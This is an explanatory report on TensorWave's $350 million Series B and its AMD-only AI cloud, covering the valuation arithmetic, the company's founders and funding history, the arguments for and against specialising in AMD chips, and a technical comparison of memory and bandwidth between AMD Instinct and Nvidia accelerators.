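# TensorWave's $350 million funding round and its AMD-only AI cloud

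## The funding round and the company that raised it

TensorWave is a Las Vegas company that rents out computers for artificial intelligence (AI). It builds them only with chips from Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and buys nothing from Nvidia, which dominates the AI chip market. On 10 June 2026 TensorWave (2026) announced a sale of shares that raised $350 million and valued the company at $1.55 billion. Magnetar, a hedge fund, and AMD Ventures, through which AMD buys stakes in young companies, led the round. Maverick Silicon, Nexus Venture Partners and Western Frontier also took part. A few reports of the same round, such as ServerNews' *TensorWave привлекла $350 млн на расширение ИИ-облака с AMD Instinct* (2026), came out only in July.

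### What the $350 million bought

TensorWave calls the sale its Series B. Start-ups letter their share sales in order, and at each one the company and its investors agree on a price per share. The valuation is that price multiplied by the number of shares. A post-money valuation includes the shares just sold, and therefore the new cash, while a pre-money valuation excludes both. TensorWave's announcement does not specify which kind its $1.55 billion valuation is. *TensorWave Secures $350M in Funding, Marking Major Milestone for Nevada Innovation* (2026) gives it as post-money. That statement comes from the Nevada Governor's Office of Economic Development, whose investment programme was an early backer of the company.

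On that reading the sums are short:

- value before the round: $1.55 billion − $0.35 billion = $1.20 billion
- part of the company that the new money bought: $0.35 billion ÷ $1.55 billion = 22.6%

If $1.55 billion were the pre-money valuation, the $350 million would have bought only 18.4% of the company. The $1.20 billion figure also assumes that all the shares sold in the round were new ones issued by TensorWave. If founders or early backers sold some of their own shares, TensorWave received less than $350 million, and its value before the round was somewhat higher.

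Investors bought 22.6% of TensorWave in this round, but together they now hold more than that, because Magnetar, AMD Ventures, Maverick Silicon and Nexus had all invested before. TensorWave also lists Western Frontier as a continuing investor, although its earlier announcements don't name the firm. So the investors who agreed on the price in June largely had existing stakes, which gain value on paper when the price rises. They did pay $350 million at that price, which is some evidence for the valuation. But no new investor led the round, and an outside lead would have been a better test.

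TensorWave did not break the $350 million down by investor, so AMD's share of the money and the size of its stake are undisclosed. Headlines such as The Next Web's *TensorWave raises $350M led by AMD to build an Nvidia-free AI cloud* describe AMD's role fairly but don't show how much it invested. AMD both supplies TensorWave and owns part of it, and it has also taken stakes in other buyers of its chips.

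### What TensorWave rents out

The chips are accelerators, which most people in the industry call GPUs (graphics processing units) because engineers first designed them to draw images. An accelerator does a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. AI models need this because most of the work of running one is multiplying big tables of numbers. AMD sells its data-centre accelerators under the name Instinct, and TensorWave has bought the MI300X, then the MI325X and now the MI355X.

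Customers use accelerators for training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, by adjusting them over a huge number of examples. For a large model, this can occupy thousands of connected accelerators for weeks. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, and can need far less hardware at a time. In 2025, TensorWave's inference service ran Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a single accelerator, and DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion, on one server of eight. But inference goes on for as long as people use the model, so a popular model may need many such servers. TensorWave sells machine time for both training and inference. Jander (2026), in *TensorWave Scores $350 Million to Advance Its AMD Cloud*, saw the round mainly as support for inference, and thought it notable that TensorWave's chief executive spoke of serving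 enterprises rather than the giant cloud companies.

A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out accelerators. General clouds such as Amazon's rent them out too, along with storage, databases and much else. The best-known neoclouds, CoreWeave and Nebius, rely almost entirely on Nvidia's chips. A neocloud buys accelerators, leases data-centre space with power and cooling, connects the machines, and charges customers for time on them. Small customers pay by the hour, while large ones sign up for a fixed period. Piotr Tomasik, TensorWave's president, has mentioned contracts of up to $240 million.

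Whether this makes money depends on how quickly the rent pays back the machines. The most useful public figures for TensorWave are in The Next Platform's *How Is Neocloud TensorWave Paying for Its Fairly Large AMD Cluster?* (2025), which concerns a cluster of 8,192 MI325X accelerators that the company was then installing. The Next Platform estimated the cost at about $365 million, of which about $240 million went on the accelerators and the rest on servers and networking. TensorWave's listed price was $2.25 per accelerator per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so a cluster with every chip rented all year at that price would bring in

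8,192 × 8,760 × $2.25 ≈ $161 million.

At that rate the rent would cover the purchase in about two years and three months. If customers rented only 70% of the hours, it would take a little over three years. Both figures leave out electricity, space, staff and interest, and optimistically assume that the rental price holds as newer chips come on the market. However, The Next Platform's cost is an outsider's estimate and may be too high. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Las Vegas-based startup secures $100M in funding* (2025) put a server with eight accelerators at around $250,000. At that price, 1,024 servers would cost $256 million, though this may exclude the network. Either way, a neocloud, which Tomasik has called "a capital hog", pays for its machines at the start and earns the money back over years.

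It also explains why neocloud prices get so much attention. The Next Platform argued that a neocloud needs both lower prices than the big clouds and a niche. TensorWave's niche is AMD chips.

People in this industry usually describe a site by its electric power in megawatts, or millions of watts, rather than by its number of chips. One reason is that a new accelerator may do the work of several old ones, so a count that mixes chips of different ages is a poor measure of computing capacity. Another is that power is often scarce. A site's grid connection, transformers and cooling limit what an operator can install there and take a long time to build, and landlords lease space by the megawatt. SiliconANGLE's *Data center infrastructure startup TensorWave raises $350M* (2026), which draws on an interview the chief executive gave to The Wall Street Journal, reports that TensorWave runs three sites,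 each with 10,000 AMD accelerators and about 14 megawatts. If those figures are right, each accelerator and its share of the other equipment use 1.4 kilowatts, or roughly 700 accelerators to the megawatt.

Some megawatt figures include only the IT load, which is the power the computers draw, while others also include cooling and electrical losses. A larger difference is between operating capacity, which powers machines that are running now, and contracted capacity, which a company has a right to use now or later, even if the site hasn't been built. When TensorWave said in June that it had secured "more than 2 gigawatts" (2,000 megawatts), it was referring to contracted capacity.

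### The founders and the earlier rounds

Two of TensorWave's three founders had rented out unusual chips before. Darrick Horton, the chief executive, studied physics and mechanical engineering at Andrews University and worked on nuclear fusion at Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced-projects division. He also did NASA-funded research on plasma physics and worked with LIGO, the gravitational-wave project, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Darrick Horton*. In 2017 he founded VaultMiner Technologies, a cryptocurrency-mining company in Cheyenne, Wyoming. As far as The Next Platform could establish, VaultMiner made heavy use of FPGAs, chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure, and eventually became VMAccel, a cloud service that rented out FPGAs. Horton was 28 at the time of the Series B, according to the opening of the Journal's article as reprinted in Telecomlive's *Anti-Nvidia data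 center startup is valued at $1.55 billion*.

Jeff Tatarchuk, the chief growth officer, co-founded VMAccel, according to The Org's *Jeff Tatarchuk*. He then spent a short time at Let's Rolo, a maker of digital business cards, where he met Tomasik. Tomasik had been a founder and the chief technology officer of Influential, which used AI to match brands with social media influencers. The advertising group Publicis bought Influential in 2024 for about $500 million, according to *TensorWave Las Vegas* (2025), a profile by the Las Vegas Global Economic Alliance (LVGEA), the local development agency.

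Tomasik told the agency that the team began looking at AMD's chips in mid-2023, when Nvidia's were hard to get. Horton gave the Journal a more principled but compatible reason. He said he doesn't like "buying things from monopolies" because the buyer has little leverage.

The three founded the company in late 2023. Most accounts give December, but TensorWave gave November in its application for state tax relief, which is part of the Nevada Governor's Office of Economic Development's *Tensorwave Inc. Board Packet* (2025). Within a month of the launch, the company had about $2.2 million from StartUpNV, a Nevada start-up organisation.

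The state followed in February 2024, when Battle Born Growth, a Nevada programme that invests federal money meant for small businesses, put in $500,000, according to the Nevada Governor's Office of Economic Development's *Annual Report Regarding the Nevada Battle Born Growth Escalator, Inc*. The programme had already invested $50,000 in Let's Rolo, which involved some of the same people, in 2022. In May 2025 the state also granted TensorWave tax reductions worth an estimated $210,105 over ten years, in return for 60 jobs at an average of $58 an hour and $1 million of equipment for its Las Vegas headquarters. The equipment spending is tiny next to the cost of a cluster, and the company matters more to the state as an investment. Karsten Heise, who oversees the programme's strategy, said in June 2026 that venture funds often write off around 60% of their investments and depend on the roughly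 5% that do exceptionally well. This helps explain why the state celebrated the Series B, and it is a reason to read the state's praise of the company with caution.

TensorWave (2024) announced its first large raise, $43 million, on 8 October 2024. Nexus led the round, and AMD Ventures was already among the investors. TensorWave raised the money through a SAFE, or "simple agreement for future equity". As Data Center Dynamics' *AI GPU cloud platform TensorWave closes $43m funding round* explains, the investor pays immediately and gets a right to shares later, typically when the company next sells shares at an agreed price. A SAFE is not a loan, and it lets both sides postpone valuing a very young company. TensorWave planned to spend the money on staff, data-centre space and thousands of MI300X accelerators.

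The Series A followed on 14 May 2025. TensorWave raised $100 million in a round led by Magnetar and AMD Ventures, which also led the Series B a year later. Maverick Silicon and Nexus put in more money, and Prosperity7, a fund belonging to the Saudi oil company Aramco, joined them. Prosperity7 is not on the list of investors for the Series B. Much of the money was for the cluster of 8,192 MI325X accelerators. The Next Platform placed this cluster in Las Vegas, but *Tensorwave*, a review of the company's service by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, analysts who have used its machines, puts it in Tucson, Arizona. Tucson is more likely, since the Review-Journal's list of TensorWave's data centres at the time included sites in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Florida but none in Nevada.

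TensorWave also said in May 2025 that it would end the year with a revenue run rate above $100 million, twenty times the year before. A run rate projects the current pace of sales over a full year, so a company can reach a $100 million run rate in December having taken in much less since January. The Review-Journal reported the figure as existing revenue, which looks like a misreading of the target. The new cluster alone could meet the target if customers rented about 62% of its hours at list price.

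TensorWave published no valuation for its May 2025 Series A, so investors' estimate of its worth at that time is less certain. The Next Web gave roughly $400 million and described the new valuation as nearly four times that. Awesome Capital's *Anti-Nvidia startup valued at $1.55B* (2026), a blog summary of the Journal's report, also says the valuation nearly quadrupled. Entrepreneur Loop's *How TensorWave Challenges Nvidia with a $350M All-AMD Bet* describes it as "roughly tripling". The $400 million may well come from a single source, the Journal's article, and is best treated as a press figure.

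If the $400 million figure is right and is a post-money valuation, both descriptions can be correct. The new valuation of $1.55 billion is 3.9 times $400 million, but it includes $350 million of new cash, which does not make shares bought in 2025 worth more. To measure the rise in the share price, the right comparison is with the value just before the new money arrived, $1.20 billion, which is three times $400 million, assuming TensorWave issued few other shares in between. Entrepreneur Loop did not explain how it arrived at its figure, so this may be a coincidence. Nevada's accounts ought to help, since the state revalued its own stake, but both the 2024 report and the Nevada Governor's Office of Economic Development's *Nevada Battle Born Growth Escalator, Inc. Annual Report 2025* (2025) print the new value with its digits garbled.

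TensorWave's announced funding since its founding totals about $495 million, or slightly less if the earliest money was part of the SAFE. About 70% of that came in June 2026.

### What the money is for

TensorWave announced that the Series B would pay for new clusters of MI355X accelerators in several North American regions, for training large language models and high-volume inference. It also plans to hire engineers, operations staff and salespeople, and to keep investing in its Las Vegas headquarters. Horton told the Journal, according to SiliconANGLE, that the money would go on chips, power-supply equipment and other gear, which TensorWave installs in space leased from data-centre operators. Entrepreneur Loop, a less reliable source, reported that the staff would grow from about 160 to between 300 and 400 within a year, and that Horton wanted 100,000 accelerators in place by 2027.

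The $350 million is small relative to those plans. The Next Platform estimated that the 2025 cluster cost about $44,600 per accelerator, including servers and networking. At that price the whole round would buy just under 8,000 accelerators, roughly one more cluster like the one TensorWave already had. A hundred thousand would cost about $4.5 billion, and probably more for the MI355X, which is a newer chip. In 2025 The Next Platform asked how a company with $143 million of investors' money could pay for a $365 million cluster, and whether loans secured on the chips themselves were part of the answer. The same question applies to the Series B on a larger scale. Shareholders' money can cover only a fraction of such an expansion, and its main use may be to persuade lenders, landlords and large customers to commit the rest. One very large customer has since committed. Dina (2026) reported in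 *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that in November 2026, five months after investors set the price of the round, TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with 457 megawatts of capacity over six years.

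## The arguments for and against a cloud built only on AMD chips

Most neoclouds rent out Nvidia's accelerators, and a few offer AMD's alongside them. TensorWave's founders and backers think offering only AMD's makes a better business. Some doubters question the company's financing, and others question the chips. These doubts are largely separate, since TensorWave could go broke even if AMD's accelerators are excellent.

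### The case for an AMD-only cloud

The supporters of an AMD-only cloud are AMD, Magnetar and the founders of TensorWave, all of whom have a financial interest in the company. Taken together, their public statements make an argument with five premises.

1. Buyers of AI computing want a second supplier. A customer with nowhere else to go has to pay what the supplier asks. Horton said that Nvidia had become "a monopoly by default" by 2023 and that customers already wanted to diversify, as SiliconANGLE reported. Tatarchuk told theCUBE, a video programme about business technology, that TensorWave's early customers were "tired of giving all of their margin to Jensen", meaning Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.
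2. AMD can be that supplier. Horton called it "the only credible challenger" at an event that AMD sponsored in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI cloud strategy drives TensorWave's approach* (2026).
3. Large models need a lot of memory. While a model runs, its parameters sit in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with each accelerator. If they don't fit, the operator has to split the model across several accelerators, which then spend time exchanging data. AMD's new MI455X has 432 gigabytes of this memory and Nvidia's competing Rubin has 288, according to Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*
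4. Computing power is scarce, so customers will go to whoever can deliver it. Ross Laser, Magnetar's president, spoke in TensorWave's June announcement of "urgent demand" for providers that are both fast and reliable. Tomasik argued in November that the ability to deliver hundreds of megawatts would decide which companies can serve the leading AI developers, as Dina reported.
5. A company that runs one kind of chip runs it better. Tatarchuk's version is that with split loyalties "it's harder for us to be the best at one". Tomasik has also pointed to TensorWave's "deep specialization in AMD technology", in a remark that Dataconomy (2025) quoted.

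If all five hold, an AMD-only cloud should be able to rent out its machines at prices that cover their cost. Laser concluded that TensorWave could become one of the most important providers of AMD-based computing.

AMD has a further reason to support TensorWave, because every cloud that runs AMD's chips well makes them easier to sell elsewhere. Sagi Paz, the head of AMD Ventures, said in the same announcement that the company's approach "aligns strongly with the AMD ecosystem". AMD could therefore gain from TensorWave even if the shares did badly. Magnetar has disclosed no such second source of profit, so its judgement of TensorWave as a business is a little more informative.

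The first four premises would support renting out AMD's chips, but only the claim about specialising is a reason not to rent out Nvidia's as well.

### Doubts about the money

The Next Web stated the financial objection in June under the heading "AMD is funding its own customer".

1. AMD invests in TensorWave, and TensorWave spends much of its investors' money on AMD's accelerators. Some of AMD's sales to TensorWave therefore use AMD's own money. They are poor evidence of what independent buyers want, and so is a share price that AMD helped to set.
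2. TensorWave needs years to earn back the cost of its machines, and it will do so only if computing power stays scarce and AMD's share of the market holds up. A valuation of $1.55 billion for a three-year-old company assumes that both the shortage and AMD's share of it will keep growing.
3. If the shortage ends, rents fall, but the payments on loans and leases don't.

On this view, the valuation is largely a bet on the shortage. Tatarchuk accepts much of this for the industry as a whole. In the same interview, he predicted that some neoclouds would fail because they couldn't keep up with their financing terms, or because a customer stopped paying and wasn't replaced. According to the trade publication Capacity, data-centre investors increasingly prefer to let space to the giant cloud companies, whose credit is easier to judge, and look for outside guarantees when the tenant is a neocloud.

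Supporters can reasonably reply that AMD's money does not by itself show that demand is weak, because suppliers throughout this industry back their customers. The Next Web itself noted that Nvidia had put more than $40 billion into AI companies in 2026, including $2 billion into Nebius. According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nvidia also promises some neoclouds a minimum income on their accelerators in exchange for a share of any revenue above it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth, argued that large lenders will finance AI computing if an established supplier takes on part of the risk.

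However, Epoch AI's example was Anthropic, a leading AI developer that had committed to years of payments. The supplier's support made those payments more dependable but did not replace them. TensorWave announced no customer on that scale until its OpenAI contract in November, so the objection was stronger when investors set the price in June than it is now.

### Doubts about the chips

The second objection grants that TensorWave can raise money and asks who will want what it buys.

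1. Nvidia's software is ahead. Programs use accelerators through a layer of software, called CUDA on Nvidia's chips and ROCm on AMD's, and many companies have complained that ROCm is harder to use and has more bugs. Horton's answer is that it is now "pretty much plug-and-play". But Shan and colleagues, who work at SemiAnalysis, found that AMD's programmers still have far too few stable machines on which to develop and test it.
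2. Nvidia's systems are ahead. Helios, which joins 72 MI455X accelerators in one rack, is AMD's first product of its kind. Shan and colleagues reported in July 2026 that production was ramping up slowly, partly because of unreliable connections inside the rack. They expected Nvidia's rival rack to be in large-scale use first.
3. Buyers can use AMD to bargain with Nvidia without buying much from AMD. What they need is a believable threat to switch.
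4. If so, demand for AMD's chips is a second choice. It would shrink once Nvidia's chips became easier to get or cheaper, and an AMD-only cloud would have nothing else to rent out.

The premise that buyers want AMD's chips mainly to bargain with Nvidia uses the supporters' own point about leverage against them. Oracle, which runs one of the large general clouds, declared in December 2025 that it would work with all chip suppliers, and PC Gamer thought this could be described as "a warning shot" to Nvidia. That does not show that Oracle wants AMD's chips mainly as a threat. OpenAI and Meta have each agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD's accelerators, which seems too much to be only a bargaining tactic. But AMD is also giving both companies rights to its shares as they buy, so their orders are an imperfect measure of how much they like the chips.

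Shan and colleagues, who say they report more bugs in AMD's software than anyone else, once gave AMD no chance of catching Nvidia. They now give it "a great chance of success", provided that it fixes the production of Helios and the shortage of test machines. Jander expected AMD to "play second fiddle" to Nvidia among enterprises for the foreseeable future but still thought TensorWave's strategy made sense. TensorWave needs only a small part of a very large market, so it can run a profitable cloud on AMD chips even if AMD remains a distant second.

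### Does specialising make a better cloud?

Running thousands of accelerators as one machine is hard whoever makes them. The operator has to notice failing parts, remove bad servers from use, share the cluster among many jobs and keep the network and storage running. Nvidia supplies much of the monitoring software for this. A cloud that uses AMD's chips has to build more of its own, and a cloud that earns most of its money from Nvidia machines has little reason to build software for AMD's.

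The best evidence for supporters of an AMD-only cloud comes from *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), a SemiAnalysis survey that rated 84 providers and drew on interviews with more than 140 customers. It found that providers offering both AMD and Nvidia chips had a "much worse" service on AMD. The AMD machines tended to lack detailed monitoring, automatic handling of faults and a working version of Slurm, the standard program for sharing a cluster among jobs. The summary of this finding doesn't name the providers, but the gap is what one would expect if engineers focus on the chips that bring in the most revenue.

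That edition's review of TensorWave itself is less helpful to the company's case. Nanos and colleagues rated it Silver, meaning adequate with noticeable gaps. Over two months they recorded seven interruptions, some lasting hours or days. The monitoring missed important information specific to AMD's chips, and Slurm did not automatically set aside servers that failed a health check. The survey found much the same faults in the AMD services of mixed clouds, so specialising had not yet fixed them by autumn 2025.

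Storage, network switches and a power cut were among the causes of the interruptions, none of which came directly from the AMD accelerators. Any cloud has to manage such problems, and knowing AMD's chips well doesn't help much with them. An older company with more experience of large clusters probably has the advantage.

The reviewers did find TensorWave responsive, sometimes fixing a problem within hours, and thought its reliability was improving. TensorWave had risen from Bronze in the first edition of the rankings, published in March 2025 and summarised in Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*. The tests are now more than a year old, and the reviewers disclose that TensorWave lends them accelerators for other work.

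Specialising in AMD may also get TensorWave chips sooner. Tatarchuk said his earlier FPGA cloud became AMD's internal test service after AMD bought the chipmaker Xilinx. AMD sent its newest FPGAs there for debugging, and the relationship carried over to accelerators. He counted more than 150 neoclouds that compete for Nvidia's supply and fewer than ten that support AMD.

If accelerators are scarce, a good place in AMD's queue is valuable, though OpenAI and Meta are now in the queue as well. But Tatarchuk said that accelerators were available and that the bottleneck was power and data-centre space. In that case, the owner of a powered site would want to install whichever chip earns the most per megawatt, and TensorWave has given up that choice. SemiAnalysis thought that the main constraint had moved from data centres to chips by early 2026 and was moving to finance by the middle of the year.

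The main drawback of specialising is that TensorWave has no alternative if AMD's chips are late or fall short. According to Shan and colleagues, Microsoft dropped AMD after the MI300X because of unreliable memory and poor software, skipped the MI325X and MI355X, and came back for Helios. TensorWave bought both generations that Microsoft skipped. If Helios is late, a mixed cloud can offer its customers Nvidia machines, while TensorWave has to wait.

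Some of TensorWave's expertise may not carry over to Helios either. The MI455X has a different instruction set (the basic commands a chip runs) from the MI355X, so programmers have to rewrite and retest much of the low-level software. Nvidia's equivalent change is small.

Horton's complaint about monopolies also applies to TensorWave's own supply. TensorWave buys accelerators only from AMD, so it has little leverage over AMD, which is also a shareholder. It calls itself "AMD-exclusive" but promises customers that they won't get trapped with a single vendor. It can keep that promise if customers can easily move their work elsewhere. TensorWave has built ScalarLM, free software for training and running models on Nvidia or AMD chips. It also works with Modular, whose software lets customers use the same commands on both, according to an AMD case study. But a customer who can move from Nvidia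 to TensorWave in minutes can move back just as fast, while TensorWave still depends on AMD.

### Clouds that offer both

Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, argues for the opposite policy, which he calls "chip neutrality". He expects AI technology to change a lot in the next few years and says Oracle must be able to install whatever chips its customers want, according to CRN's *Why Oracle Sold Its Stake In Chip Designer Ampere*. TechRepublic's *Oracle to Deploy 50,000 AMD AI Chips in Bid to Challenge Nvidia* (2025) reported that Oracle expects strong demand for AMD's chips, especially for inference. Still, the AMD cluster Oracle announced in October 2025 was to have 50,000 accelerators, while the Nvidia system it announced the same day would give customers up to 800,000 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Given that difference, it would be natural for Oracle to give its AMD machines less attention.

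Vultr, a smaller cloud, is a more direct competitor. In July 2026 it listed the MI355X at $2.59 an hour and TensorWave listed it at $2.95, according to Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200* (2026). Specialising has not given TensorWave the lowest list price, though large customers negotiate their own prices.

A cloud does not have to be exclusive to AMD to get its help. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in February 2026 that AMD was set to guarantee a $300 million loan for Crusoe, a neocloud, to buy AMD's chips. *AMD Mirrors Nvidia Strategy With $300M Crusoe Backstop Deal* (Suresh, 2026) notes that Nvidia is an investor in Crusoe. In 2025, SemiAnalysis gave both Crusoe and Oracle a Gold rating, a tier above TensorWave's, although those ratings cover the whole service and may mostly reflect Nvidia machines.

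For a start-up that can't afford two sets of specialists, choosing one vendor is sensible, and AMD clouds had less competition. The advantage may not last. If AMD's software becomes plug-and-play, mixed clouds will find its chips easier to run and TensorWave will have more rivals, but if it doesn't, customers may stay away. TensorWave's expertise is worth most while the chips are good enough to attract customers but awkward enough that other clouds run them badly.

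### Where the two sides part

The disagreement comes down to five questions.

1. Are AMD's chips and software good enough? The test is the cost of getting the same work done, including the engineers' time, and a chip with more memory or a lower rent can still lose on that measure.
2. Do customers come unprompted? Jander noted that Luma AI and Fireworks AI, the two customers named in the June announcement, both have development agreements with AMD.
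3. How far does demand rest on AMD's money? Buyers who would have chosen AMD anyway will stay if its investments, guarantees and share deals end, and the others may not.
4. Will the sites get built? TensorWave had only 35 megawatts installed in November 2026, the month in which its planned Texas lease fell through, according to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026).
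5. Will rents cover the cost? Even full data centres lose money if prices fall faster than TensorWave pays for its machines.

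## AMD's Instinct chips: memory, bandwidth and racks

The case for an AMD-only cloud relies heavily on the claim that AMD's accelerators hold more data than Nvidia's. Data sheets can largely settle this, because they list how much memory each chip has and how fast the chip can read it. How fast the chips run real workloads also depends on software.

### The chips on paper

The table compares the Instinct chips that TensorWave has bought or adopted with their Nvidia competitors. The MI355X has two competitors because Nvidia sold an early and a later version of its Blackwell generation.

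| Chip | Released | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 8-bit arithmetic (petaflops) | Maximum power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | December 2023 | 192 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 750 |
| Nvidia H100 | late 2022 | 80 | 3.35 | 2.0 | 700 |
| AMD MI325X | October 2024 | 256 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 1,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | mid-2024 | 141 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 700 |
| AMD MI355X | June 2025 | 288 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 1,400 |
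| Nvidia B200 | late 2024 | 192 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 1,200 |
| Nvidia B300 | second half of 2025 | 288 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 1,400 |
| AMD MI455X | July 2026 | 432 | 23.3 | 20.1 | over 2,000 (press report) |
| Nvidia Rubin | second half of 2026 | 288 | 22 | 17.5 | 2,300 (rumour) |

These figures come from the chipmakers, except for the last two power figures. Bandwidth is how fast an accelerator can read its memory, and a terabyte (TB) is 1,000 gigabytes. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. The arithmetic column gives peak speeds for numbers stored in 8 bits, or one byte. The MI355X, the B200 and later chips also handle 4-bit numbers, at least twice as fast. Nvidia often advertises 8-bit speeds twice as high as those in the table, but they apply only when half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip, and few developers build models that way.

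AMD's specification list for the MI455X has no power figure. AlgeriaTech, a minor news site, put the chip's power draw at over 2 kilowatts. TweakTown's *AMD's confirms Instinct MI400 series AI GPUs drop in 2026*, the source of the rumour about Rubin, mentioned 2,500 watts for an AMD chip of the same generation. AlgeriaTech put a full Helios rack at nearly 245 kilowatts. That is 3.4 kilowatts for each accelerator and its share of the other equipment, so a megawatt of IT load would run about 290 accelerators. TensorWave's existing sites seem to run about 700 older accelerators per megawatt.

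### What fits in memory

An operator first has to fit the model's parameters into memory. The largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 GB at two bytes each. Clouds usually rent accelerators in servers of eight. Eight MI300Xs have 1,536 GB between them, enough to hold the model, but eight H100s have 640 GB, so an operator using H100s would need a second server.

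This example slightly overstates AMD's advantage. The model also fits on eight H200s, which have 1,128 GB of memory, and Nvidia was already bringing out the H200 when Meta released the model in July 2024. Operators can also round each parameter to one byte, usually with little loss of quality. The model then takes 405 GB and fits on the H100s as well.

Developers have since moved to larger models and smaller numbers. A model with a trillion parameters at half a byte each takes 500 GB. On current chips that means:

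- three B200s, with 576 GB between them
- two MI355Xs, two B300s or two Rubins, also with 576 GB
- two MI455Xs, with 864 GB

This model needs two chips on either the MI455X or Rubin, but the AMD pair has 364 GB of memory left over, compared with 76 GB on the Nvidia pair.

Conversations fill that space. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. The software stores intermediate results for every earlier token, because recomputing them each time would be very slow. Engineers call this store the key-value cache. Its size in bytes is

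2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens.

Layers are the successive stages of the model. In each layer, several units called heads draw information from earlier tokens. For each token, each head stores a key, used to find relevant tokens, and a value, which carries the information. The 2 counts the key and the value. The head dimension is how many numbers make up each key or value.

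Llama 3.3, the 70-billion-parameter model that TensorWave ran on a single accelerator, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At two bytes per number, one token takes

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

and a conversation of 128,000 tokens, about the longest the model accepts, takes 42 GB. The parameters themselves take 70 GB at one byte each. An H100 would have 10 GB left, enough for about 30,000 tokens in all. An MI300X has room for two conversations of the full length, a Rubin for five and an MI455X for eight.

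Most conversations are much shorter than that, and some newer models need far less space per token. DeepSeek's models, for example, compress the keys and values before storing them. But AI agents need more memory because they work through long tasks and read many documents.

### Why bandwidth limits speed

To write one token, an accelerator has to read every parameter the model uses. If it is serving a single request, it spends nearly all its time on this reading, which gives a ceiling:

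tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

For Llama 3.3 at one byte per parameter, the ceiling is 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second on an H100, 114 on an MI355X and 333 on an MI455X. A long conversation lowers the ceiling because the accelerator also has to read the cache. With 128,000 tokens of history, the MI355X's ceiling falls to about 71.

The arithmetic units are almost idle during this. Each parameter is used in about two calculations per token, so at 333 tokens per second the MI455X would do 47 trillion calculations per second, or 0.2% of its 8-bit peak.

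Operators therefore serve many requests together, which they call batching. The accelerator reads each parameter once and uses it for every request in the batch, so ten requests produce nearly ten times as much text from the same parameter reads. Ignoring the cache, the MI455X could handle about 430 requests at a time before arithmetic rather than bandwidth became the limit.

The cache can't be left aside for long, though. Each conversation has its own, and batching does not save any of the reading. This makes it possible to estimate what extra memory is worth. Suppose an accelerator has memory M and bandwidth W, the parameters take P, and each conversation takes K. An operator who fills the memory can serve (M − P) ÷ K conversations. Every step reads the whole memory and adds one token to each conversation, and there are W ÷ M steps per second. Multiplying the two gives

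total tokens per second = (W ÷ K) × (1 − P ÷ M).

With Llama 3.3 and conversations of 8,000 tokens, K, the cache memory each conversation needs, is 2.6 GB. An MI455X could serve 138 conversations at once and produce about 7,450 tokens per second in total, while a Rubin could serve 83 and produce about 6,350. The MI455X has 50% more memory but produces only 17% more text. Each of its users also gets text more slowly, at 54 tokens per second instead of 77, because the chip has more data to read at each step.

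The result is very different when the parameters nearly fill the memory. With the trillion-parameter model on two chips, the AMD pair has 42% of its memory free for conversations, compared with 13% for the Nvidia pair, and would produce over three times as much text. An operator with Rubins would probably spread the model over four chips, and if both sides did so, AMD's advantage would fall to about a third. These estimates ignore arithmetic limits, working space and the time chips spend exchanging data, so they are more useful as a guide to proportions than as predictions. They suggest that AMD's extra memory is worth most when a model only just fits, and much less when the operator can spread it over many well-connected chips.

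Capacity is more valuable than the formula implies, for two reasons. First, conversations pause, for instance while an agent waits for a program to finish. The accelerator doesn't have to read a paused conversation's cache, but if the software has discarded the cache, the accelerator must compute it again. Second, mixture-of-experts models are popular. These models are divided into many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek R1, for example, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. At one byte per parameter, the chips have to hold 671 GB but read only about 37 GB of parameters for each token of a single request. Batching raises the amount they read, because different requests use different sub-networks.

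### Has AMD kept its lead?

AMD's advantage looks largest if one compares each new Instinct chip with the Nvidia chip on sale at the time. Nvidia then released a better chip, usually within about half a year. The next table shows the largest mainstream chip from each company over time.

| Period | AMD | Nvidia | AMD's memory relative to Nvidia's | AMD's bandwidth relative to Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
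| December 2023 | MI300X | H100 | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Mid-2024 | MI300X | H200 | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| End of 2024 | MI325X | B200 | 1.3 times | 0.75 times |
| June 2025 | MI355X | B200 | 1.5 times | equal |
| End of 2025 | MI355X | B300 | equal | equal |
| Second half of 2026 | MI455X | Rubin | 1.5 times | 1.06 times |

AMD's bandwidth advantage was always smaller than its capacity advantage, and it disappeared when Nvidia released the B200. The capacity advantage lasted until the B300, which matched the MI355X's 288 GB. Nvidia's first Blackwell chips had 192 GB, as TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* noted.

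The MI455X reopened AMD's lead in memory capacity by using more stacks of high-bandwidth memory chips. It has twelve 36 GB stacks, according to Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Instinct MI455X*, while the MI355X has eight. AMD's small bandwidth lead over Nvidia's Rubin is less secure. TensorWave's *Built for AI Factories*, written before the launch, listed the MI455X at 19.6 TB/s, which would have put it behind Rubin. AMD's final specification is 23.3 TB/s. CUDO Compute, a reseller, warned in its guide *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* that early Rubin chips might miss their 22 TB/s target.

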